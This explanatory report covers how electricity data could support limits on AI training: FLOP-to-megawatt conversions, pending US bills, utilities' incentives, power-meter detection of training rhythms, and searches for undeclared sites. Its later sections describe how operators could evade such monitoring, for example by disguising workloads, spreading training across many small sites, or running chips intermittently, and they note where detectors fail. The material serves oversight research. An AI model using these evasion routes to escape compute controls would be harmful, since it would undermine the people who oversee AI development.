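# Electricity, Power Companies and the Feasibility of Limits on AI Computing

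## How limits on AI computing depend on electricity

Compute governance is the proposal to oversee advanced AI by monitoring, capping or licensing the computing that companies use to develop it. An AI model acquires its abilities by learning from data in a long computation called a training run, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both take place in data centers and use a great deal of electricity. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing capacity, draws 700 watts by itself, more than half the average power use of an American home.

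A developer who wants to train a very large model has to buy power or build a power plant. Power companies keep meter readings and can disconnect customers, but they also make money from data centers, in some cases a lot. Regulators set many of the terms of sale, and households share the grid and part of its cost. Whether a government could use this system to observe or slow AI development depends partly on how closely electricity use tracks computing and partly on what these parties want.

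### Why computing looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, is the best-known statement of the case. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy at almost no cost, but computing requires chips, which are physical objects.

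The paper draws four properties of AI computing from this. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a big building with a large power supply. Chips are excludable, meaning that a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can keep a published algorithm from a reader. Computing is quantifiable because people can count chips and operations. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating several steps, including chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

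Electricity has some of the same properties, since utilities measure it for billing and can cut it off. But its supply is much less concentrated. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find undeclared AI chips, estimates that the United States has 12,000 to 15,000 utility-scale power plants. AI chips also have a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas a megawatt (MW) of electricity, enough for roughly 800 average US homes, can power a steel mill as easily as a training run.

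Sastry and colleagues also warned that some dangerous specialized models need little computing and that developers have reasons to evade controls. Oversight could expose private information or concentrate power in whoever runs it. Better algorithms also weaken a limit by letting developers reach the same capability with less computing. This is a serious problem at present rates of progress. Parshall assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If so, a limit fixed in 2026 would by 2027 allow models that would have needed three times as much computing in 2026.

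An overseer has different tasks under monitoring, capping and licensing. Under monitoring, a developer or cloud company must report what computing it has and how it uses it, but does not need permission. Under a cap, no one may exceed a set quantity, such as 10^26 FLOP in one training run. (A FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is the unit researchers use to measure the size of training runs.) Under licensing, the overseer decides case by case whether to permit a training run, a data center or the release of a finished model.

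Electricity matters more to some limits on AI computing than to others. An official deciding whether to license a model's release wants test results, and power records would add little. Enforcing a cap requires measuring computing during a run, including computing that the developer would prefer not to report. For this, a utility's meter can provide evidence that the developer does not control.

### What the United States has proposed

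As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that caps or licenses AI training. Three serious bills are in circulation, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

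The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the clearest compute threshold. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. California and New York use the same number in their own laws on frontier models. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years. The bill does not use electricity as a criterion. It lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is odd if algorithmic progress keeps making risky capabilities possible with smaller training runs. Representative Lori Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on November 19, and Hashim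 and colleagues describe that revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The licensing bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a limit on computing. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would provide for safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce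 Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing is the most obvious input, and a regulator could plausibly count electricity as another. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as a way to formalize what the administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until December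 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The July FRONTIER text sets a compute threshold, but there is no sign of a power threshold anywhere. Jacobs' announcement gives no figure in FLOP or megawatts, and the Transformer comparison mentions none for any of the three bills. An older Senate proposal involved an energy agency but also used a compute threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that in 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing for developers above that threshold, in a program inside the Department of Energy. The senators presumably chose the department for its expertise in running the national laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons.

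### From FLOP to megawatts

Energy regulation does use megawatts. A federal survey of data centers' electricity use starts at 1 MW, reliability rules for large computing sites at 50 MW, and Texas's Senate Bill 6 at 75 MW. To compare these lines with a threshold like 10^26 FLOP, one needs to know how fast a chip computes and how much power it takes. The calculation has two steps:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of running)

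site power = number of chips × power per chip

Parshall supplies the inputs for the H100. The chip can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that speeds up training. He assumes that a real training run achieves 40% of that peak, a share called utilization. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.28 kW per chip including processors, memory and fans. Actual jobs use around 80% of the rated power, or about 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, and Parshall's middle value of 60% brings the total to about 1.6 kW per chip.

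A run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the FRONTIER threshold, needs about 40,000 chip-years, since each chip completes about 7.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer who can wait two years (740 days, in Parshall's calculation) needs about 20,000 chips and 32 MW. Finishing in 90 days takes about 162,000 chips and 260 MW.

Either way, the run uses about 560 gigawatt-hours, because an operation uses the same energy whether a chip performs it this month or next year. A limit on megawatts therefore caps the computing a site can do per day, but the total keeps rising for as long as the developer runs the site. A limit on total computing would correspond to a budget in megawatt-hours. To enforce one, an overseer would have to add up a site's consumption over months and know how much of it went to training.

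The effect of a speed limit depends on how long developers are willing to wait. Parshall uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting. Hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow during a run, so if the run is too long, a rival who starts later with these advantages finishes first. If hardware, algorithms and budgets improve at yearly rates g_H, g_S and g_I, the longest sensible run lasts 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years. This is about four and a half months at today's rates, and would be about two years under an international regime that held back chips, research and spending.

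Rules that slow the whole field also make a power cap less effective. The more they slow it, the longer a developer can wait for results, and the more total computing it can do with the same number of megawatts. With H100s, a 50 MW site could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in four and a half months and about 1.6 × 10^27 in two years.

Over a fixed 90 days, H100s at the three regulatory thresholds would perform roughly 4 × 10^24, 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more computing with the same power. Parshall's figures imply that an air-cooled Nvidia B200 server uses about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and a liquid-cooled GB200 server about 0.85 kW. These values give the following totals in FLOP.

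| Site power over 90 days | H100 | B200, air-cooled | GB200, liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 50 MW | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 75 MW | 2.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 26 MW for 90 days with H100s, or about 16 MW with B200s. A developer could cross the FRONTIER threshold at a site too small for either the 50 MW or the 75 MW rule to cover, or could divide the run between two such sites. The 1 MW survey would cover those sites and many others that have never trained a frontier model. Some proposals set far lower thresholds. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Parshall estimates that a cluster of about that size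 draws 26 kW, about as much as 20 homes.

These conversions are rough, and the errors compound. A developer who trains at 16-bit precision gets 989 trillion operations a second from an H100, half the 8-bit rate, and so needs twice the power for the same number of operations. Cooling efficiency also varies a lot between buildings, and large purpose-built data centers tend to be more efficient. Over 90 days, 50 MW yields about 7 × 10^25 FLOP with H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and the worst cooling in Parshall's range, and about 4.5 × 10^26 with GB200s, 8-bit arithmetic and the best cooling. These estimates differ by a factor of six for the same meter reading, and the 10^26 threshold falls between them. An overseer who knows only the megawatts can rule out very large runs at small sites, but also needs to know which chips are in the building and what they were doing to tell whether a particular run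 crossed a legal threshold.

Raising the price of electricity would constrain AI developers less than restricting their access to it. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a normal rate for a large US industrial customer, the electricity for a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $45 million. Developers that the FRONTIER Act classes as "large" spend at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and those it classes as "very large" spend at least $10 billion. A tax that doubled the price of power wouldn't change such a company's plans much, but a two-year wait for a grid connection might.

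### Training, inference and total demand

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the agency projects that this will double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for around three quarters of the growth, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Spread evenly over the year, the increase equals a constant load of nearly 60,000 MW. The agency also expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory to hold back growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids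 can now support. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that U.S. data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national electricity consumption.

A single training run uses little electricity compared with these totals. The 560 gigawatt-hours needed for 10^27 FLOP are about 0.12% of what data centers used in 2025, and a run ten times larger would take about 1.2%.

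This understates the computing needed to develop a model, since companies also run experiments, abandon failed attempts and generate synthetic data. The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well, and it generates them the same way it answers customers. The July FRONTIER text counts the computing used for these trial answers as training. Training and inference would be hard to tell apart from a power bill alone, although Parshall cites work that distinguishes them by the pattern of a site's power draw.

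The agency's "AI facilities" include both training and inference, so the projected growth does not show how much demand a training cap would remove. The direct effect could be close to zero for some years, because the same chips can do either job and a company barred from training a larger model can use its data center to serve the models it has. Where demand for connections exceeds what the grid can support, another customer would probably take any power the company gave up. The indirect effect might be much larger. Investors are paying for data centers partly because they expect better models, and a cap that convinced them the models would stop improving could reduce construction for inference too. How much the power sector would lose depends mainly on which effect is larger, and there is no precedent to judge by.

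### Who earns and who pays

The US power sector has several kinds of company and regulator in it, and data-center growth affects their incomes quite differently.

An investor-owned utility has a monopoly on delivering power in its territory, and in exchange a state commission sets its prices. The commission lets the utility recover its operating costs and earn a return on its investment in wires and plants, usually about 10% on the shareholders' portion, so the utility's profit comes from building. Suppose a cluster of data centers requires $1 billion of new lines and substations, and shareholders put up half. At a 10% return, they earn about $50 million in the first year and less each year as the equipment depreciates. In much of the Southeast, the utility also owns the power plants, which makes the possible investment much larger. A cap on AI training would threaten a utility's next round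 of construction more than its current sales. A utility that supplies one enormous training campus would be more exposed than one whose data centers serve many customers.

Independent generators such as Vistra and Constellation own power plants and sell the output at market prices, at their own risk. When demand grows faster than supply, they earn more for all the power they sell without a fixed-price contract, including power for households. They can also sign long-term contracts directly with technology companies. Of all the parties here, they probably have the most to lose from a cap on AI computing that reduced electricity demand, because lower prices would reduce income from plants they built decades ago and make planned ones less profitable.

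Grid operators, such as PJM in the eastern United States and ERCOT in Texas, run the regional transmission system and the wholesale market. They are nonprofits that cover their costs through fees, and they have no shareholders who would profit from growing load. They must keep supply and demand in balance while very large customers arrive faster than new power plants. A cap on AI computing might make that easier, but uncertainty about a cap would make planning harder. Operators plan years ahead using demand forecasts, and a rule that could cancel several thousand megawatts of demand would make those forecasts less reliable.

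The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. State commissions regulate retail prices and local distribution, and in many states they or a sister agency approve new power plants. Most of the Texas market is outside FERC's authority over rates. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval, and these do apply in Texas. None of these bodies earns more when data centers grow, and none is responsible for judging whether an AI model is dangerous. They can ask for information about a large load or set conditions on its connection, but they have to justify this on grounds of reliability or fair prices. Congress would most likely have to pass a statute to give them the authority to enforce a limit on AI training.

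Ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices, can gain or lose from a new customer. A grid has large fixed costs, so a customer who uses spare capacity and pays a full share of them lowers everyone else's share. If the utility has to build infrastructure for that customer, the effect on other ratepayers depends on how the state commission divides the cost. Ratepayers in regions with wholesale electricity markets also pay the higher wholesale prices that benefit generators.

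The timing of a cap on AI training would matter a great deal to ratepayers. Utilities recover the cost of a substation or power plant over decades, while a data center may close or scale back within a few years. If a cap arrives before the utility builds, ratepayers avoid the expense. If it arrives afterwards and the data center cuts its use, ratepayers may be left paying for equipment nobody needs, unless the utility commission has required the data center to sign a contract that covers the cost whether or not it takes the power.

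## Detecting AI training with a power meter at a data center

Many proposed limits on AI computing apply to training but not inference, so an inspector needs a way to tell the two apart, preferably without relying on the data center's own software. A meter on the building's power supply might do this, because second-to-second changes in power draw can indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. Researchers have begun to study how well it can.

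### Why training shows in power draw

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step on one model. Each chip processes its own batch of data, a heavy calculation that draws a lot of power. The chips then exchange results so they can all apply the same update to the model, and they draw less power while the data moves and the faster chips wait for the slowest. This cycle typically repeats about once a second. Because the chips pause together, the power draw of the whole site rises and falls at the same rate.

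Inference has no shared schedule like this. Requests arrive at irregular times, need different amounts of computation, and go to servers that mostly don't need to wait for one another. Power draw still fluctuates, sometimes a lot, but without a steady rhythm.

Meta reported that power use across a data center swung by tens of megawatts at once while it trained its Llama 3.1 model (cited in Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes power supplies to smooth these swings, estimates that a training job on 50,000 chips might alternate between 35 MW and 7 MW.

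Utilities have recorded such rhythms from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year-long record from Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, with power swings that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. The swings first looked like a grid stability problem, but the long record showed that they came from a data-center workload. The review does not say whether that workload was training.

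### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the training cycle with a single meter. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center to test it on. Companies keep most facility-scale power records private, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of power recordings from AI chips, notes that open high-resolution data is scarce even at the chip level. The researchers therefore simulated the power draw, starting from a model of training built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025).

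The simulated site has one dominant job, which accounts for 90% of peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. In half of the tests, the dominant job is a training run that repeats a cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Heavy calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% for the rest. In the other half, the dominant job is inference, which the researchers modeled from published descriptions of how servers schedule requests. The detector uses five minutes of meter readings to tell the two kinds of site apart.

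A simple detector would look for one frequency at which the power draw varies unusually strongly. In the simulation, it caught 98% of training runs when the average pace of the cycle stayed fixed. The pace of real runs drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds to hours. The detector caught 59% of simulated runs with a small drift and 23% with a larger one.

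Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the rhythm as it moves, using a technique called Viterbi tracking that comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their program cuts the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame it measures how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, on a logarithmic scale and relative to the typical strength in that frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

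score = average over frames of (relative strength at the chosen frequency − penalty for any change in frequency since the previous frame)

A training cycle that drifts slowly gets a high score because the program can follow it with few penalties. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but their frequencies are unrelated from one frame to the next, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of what the fluctuations add to the score. In one example, an inference record scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

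The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference records would exceed it. The tracker then detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift tested. These figures are for operators who don't try to hide their training. Concealment lowers the detection rate, though in small-scale experiments the most effective concealment also made training need considerably more computing.

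A 1% false-alarm rate would still be a nuisance in continuous use, because a site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day from its 288 five-minute records. Another rule adds up evidence over the day and raises an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely without a large training run. It raised false alarms on three of 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

A fairly modest meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a rhythm only shows up reliably with at least two readings per cycle. Detection fell to 32% when each reading averaged the power over a full second, because the high and low phases of a one-second cycle cancel out. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second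 to cover the whole range of frequencies.

### Simulated evidence and false matches

It is hard to know how well these results would carry over to a real site. The swings in the *EasyRider* estimate are much deeper than the simulated ones, an 80% drop compared with 30%, which should make training easier to detect. But *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which some swings took tens of seconds to repeat. The tracker doesn't search for such slow swings. An inspector could extend the search to lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

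The inference half of the simulation is probably weaker. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked it against measured data, and the false-alarm rate depends on it. They suggest that an inspector could instead set the threshold using the monitored site's own records from periods when the site was known to be free of training.

The tracker also responds to any steady rhythm, whether or not training causes it. The researchers tested five other loads with a training-like cycle, including a non-AI program that repeats a similar pattern, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests that arrive in regular pulses. Even with extra features of the power record, the detector classified all five as training in at least 97% of cases. Some ordinary inference, such as a long batch of model evaluations, may also look like training. An alarm would justify questions or a visit, but it would be weak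 evidence of a violation.

Reinforcement learning could cause the opposite error, in which the tracker misses training. Generating trial answers counts as training under the FRONTIER Act, but the chips do it by inference, so much of this work would presumably lack the steady rhythm the tracker detects.

### Sensors closer to the chip

Sensors on or beside the chips pick up more detail, and researchers have tested them on real hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, and with 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work. The readings pass through software that the data-center operator controls, so a regulator could rely on them only if the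 chips were protected against tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe, which an auditor could own, to the power cable of a single H200. The H200 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models not in its training data, but its detection rate fell for some disguised work.

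In a follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to record a chip's current during the work an operator would declare, here inference and idling, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. Run as a continuous monitor, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the method fails if the reference recordings are incomplete or unreliable. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, so a data center that serves many models to changing numbers of users would be much harder to monitor.

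| Sensor | Readings per second | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Probe on a chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Probe plus recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | 2 or more | Simulation | At least 96% of training runs detected, 1% false alarms |

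These percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy counts correct answers on every kind of work, a detection rate covers only training, and each team built its own test. The practical differences are probably more important. A 50 MW site holds about 31,000 H100s, and putting a probe on each would be a lot of work. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. One meter on the incoming supply would be much easier to install and guard, and an inspector could then use probes only on a sample of chips at sites where the meter raised an alarm.

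### How much computing took place

The tracker would be most useful for enforcing a ban on all training at a site. A compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP is harder to enforce, because the site may be allowed to fine-tune models or carry out smaller training runs. The tracker would detect those too, but it does not measure how much compute a run uses.

Every operation uses energy, so total energy use might fill this gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this idea for an operator that declares how much computing it did and an inspector who checks whether the power record is consistent with the declaration. Its measure, beta, is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the record cannot exclude, divided by the most computing the machine could have done in the same period in its declared number format. A beta of 0 means the record rules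 out any undeclared work, and a beta of 1 means the machine could have done undeclared work equal to its full capacity in that format without contradicting the record.

The energy per operation varies widely, which keeps beta from being small. The researchers measured 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use on an A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The operation that used the least energy took 0.79 trillionths of a joule, and the one that used the most took 19.5, about 25 times as much. Number format made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5. Data values made a difference of almost a factor of two, because they determine how many transistors switch. The chip's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it and assumed a factor of 1.5 based on the physics.

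Energy that the inspector cannot account for puts one limit on undeclared computing, and the time that declared work leaves free on the chip puts another. Beta is the smaller of the two:

energy limit = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ (lowest energy per undeclared operation × capacity)

time limit = unused share of capacity × speed of undeclared operations relative to declared ones

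The worst case for the inspector comes when declared work takes up about 42% of the chip's capacity. In a 16-bit format, that work draws between 144 and 287 watts, depending mainly on the data. Overhead adds between 60 and 101 watts. The inspector doesn't know where in these ranges the true values lie, so up to 184 watts could have gone to something else. At the lowest cost the researchers allow for an undeclared operation, about half a trillionth of a joule, 184 watts is enough for 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. (Beta can exceed 1 because an A100 does 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones.)

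The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the inspector has confirmed the number format and knows that the declared work really ran. It is also an upper bound, because every uncertain quantity is set to the value least favorable to the inspector, and a real chip may not have all of those values at once. In the researchers' trials, undeclared work worth 0.41 of capacity went unnoticed. The true worst case under their assumptions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be bad for enforcement.

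Further checks and assumptions lower the bound considerably. If the inspector reruns the declared work on trusted hardware to measure its energy use, beta falls to 0.34. This requires knowing the clock speed at which the monitored chip ran, which no deployable method can verify today. Without that information, beta stays at about 1. If the undeclared work also resembles a language-model layer that the researchers measured, which uses about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive case they tested, beta falls to 0.071. Ruling out the very low overhead of a chip that has just been switched on lowers it to 0.059. These last two reductions depend on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip, so 0.059 is better read as a best case than as something an inspector could achieve now.

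By a rough calculation, a 50 MW site full of H100s could do at most about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision. If the A100 results held there, an undeclared run could be as large as about 2.8 × 10^26 operations with a beta of 1.16, nearly three times the FRONTIER threshold of 10^26. With a beta of 0.059, the limit would be about 1.4 × 10^25, a seventh of the threshold, and the site would have to be about seven times larger for an undeclared run to reach the threshold. The A100 results come from individual chips' own energy counters and do not include a bound for a whole facility, where cooling and other equipment would add uncertainty.

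A power meter can probably identify the type of work a data center is doing fairly well, at least when training follows the usual cycle, but by itself it is a poor measure of how much work the data center does. To enforce a compute threshold, an inspector would also need an inventory of the chips, a way to rerun some of the declared work, and independent readings of clock speed.

### Who would own, read and pay for the meters

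Kimpson and colleagues propose that the inspecting body install and own the meter, choose its specification and protect it against tampering, while the data-center operator controls everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues do not specify who would pay. The meter would cost very little compared with a data center, and most of the expense would probably be for inspectors and secure data handling. A government could cover these costs itself or charge the operator as a condition of a license. Charging ratepayers would be harder to justify, because the monitoring would not make their power cheaper or more reliable.

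Utilities already measure large customers' power use, but billing meters typically total energy over 15 minutes or an hour, which is much too slow to show a training cycle. Control-room systems receive readings about once a second, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). That is slightly slower than the tracker needs, and the standard alarms check one location at a time. The paper proposes comparing readings across substations to spot data centers working on the same training job, and tests this on a simulated grid.

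Some utilities also have synchrophasors, instruments that report 30 or 60 times a second, which is easily fast enough. Dominion's year-long record came from these. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) describes a way to find changes in AI training loads in such data, and similar records might help the search for undeclared sites. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, plans to require even faster recorders, because current ones miss some of the oscillations that concern engineers.

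An overseer could in principle use the utilities' instruments instead of building a separate system. But utilities install these instruments to keep the grid stable and have no duty to look for AI training. They also earn money from the customers they would be reporting on, so they would probably want a legal order before handing over detailed records. An instrument at the grid connection would also not measure power that the data center generates itself.

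Utilities have reasons to limit the power swings that would help an inspector detect training. Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, limits a large customer's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a range that includes every frequency the tracker searches. At a 500 MW site this is 2% of the load, far less than the 30% drop in the simulated training runs. Such limits are good for the grid, but they would make the training signal much fainter at the utility's meter. An inspector might then need a meter inside the site, between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

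## Finding undeclared computing through grid data

A power meter inside a data center helps inspectors only if they know the data center exists. Under a cap on AI training, a developer who meant to break the rules would leave its chips unregistered and might spread them over many small sites that train one model together over the internet. Inspectors would then have to search for the sites. Utilities already record how much electricity almost every building uses, and Parshall studied whether those records would reveal the sites.

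### Training one model at many small sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the lowest limits of any major proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all individuals would have nothing to register. At the speed Parshall assumes for an H100, a single unregistered site just under the limit would need about two and a half years to do 10^24 operations.

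A developer could get around this by using more than one site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how many it would take. In a conventional run, the chips exchange results after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for several steps, about 20 in many of Rahman's scenarios. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and continue training from the result. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second is enough for these exchanges.

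The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. In Rahman's model, two sites are about 80% as efficient as a single data center with the same chips, and 34 sites are about 37% as efficient. Memory also limits the size of the AI model, because each copy has to fit on the chips at one site or a small group of sites. The developer therefore trains a smaller model than would be ideal for that much computing.

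Rahman estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, one of 10^25 FLOP 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The largest run would produce a model only about as good as one from a conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are extrapolations. The largest published DiLoCo-based run when Rahman wrote, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. Parshall uses a modified version of the same simulator, assumes connections ten times as fast, and gets 298 sites for 10^26 FLOP, or 131 if memory isn't a constraint. At Rahman's prices, hardware for 298 sites would cost about $240 million instead of $3.8 billion. The disagreement also matters to inspectors, because a run with fewer sites is harder to find.

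*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. Rahman also favors a chip registry, as well as whistleblower rewards, and writes that a frontier-scale cluster split into small enough pieces would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means."

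A registry has a gap, though, because most chips already in use have no built-in way to verify their location, and their owners can't easily add one. A search of electricity records would cover any chip that draws power from the grid, regardless of when its owner bought it. Parshall's results suggest that Rahman was too pessimistic about electrical detection, at least for runs of some sizes.

### A small site on its own meter

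A site with 16 H100s would draw 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 homes, and would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that typically serves a home. It would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall concludes that such a site is very unlikely to be in a home, which leaves commercial and industrial premises.

About 943,000 US commercial buildings, 16% of the total, use more than 25 kW on average, so average use alone doesn't narrow the search much. The steadiness of a building's power use is more helpful, because most businesses use far more power when they are open than when they are closed. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. It is around 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an AI site that never stops. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load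 factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, about 7,000 would look as steady as an AI site, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the real number could be quite different.

Utilities have most of the data they would need to find undeclared computing. About 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters, which record usage every 15 minutes or every hour, often enough to calculate a customer's load factor (average demand divided by peak demand). An operator could look more like an ordinary business by running its chips only half the time, but it would need about twice as many chips to do the same training in the same time.

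Parshall also tried to detect small sites from further up the grid, by adding power traces from real training jobs to recordings from the Caltech campus. At the main supply of a single building, the detector caught nearly every time a site switched on. At a supply point almost as large as a typical feeder (the line that carries power from a substation to its customers), the results were much less reliable and varied with the site's wiring and the season. False alarms are also a problem, since one a day on each of the country's 200,000 or so feeders would add up to about six million a month. For a national search, customers' own meters look like a much better place to start.

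### How many inspections a search would take

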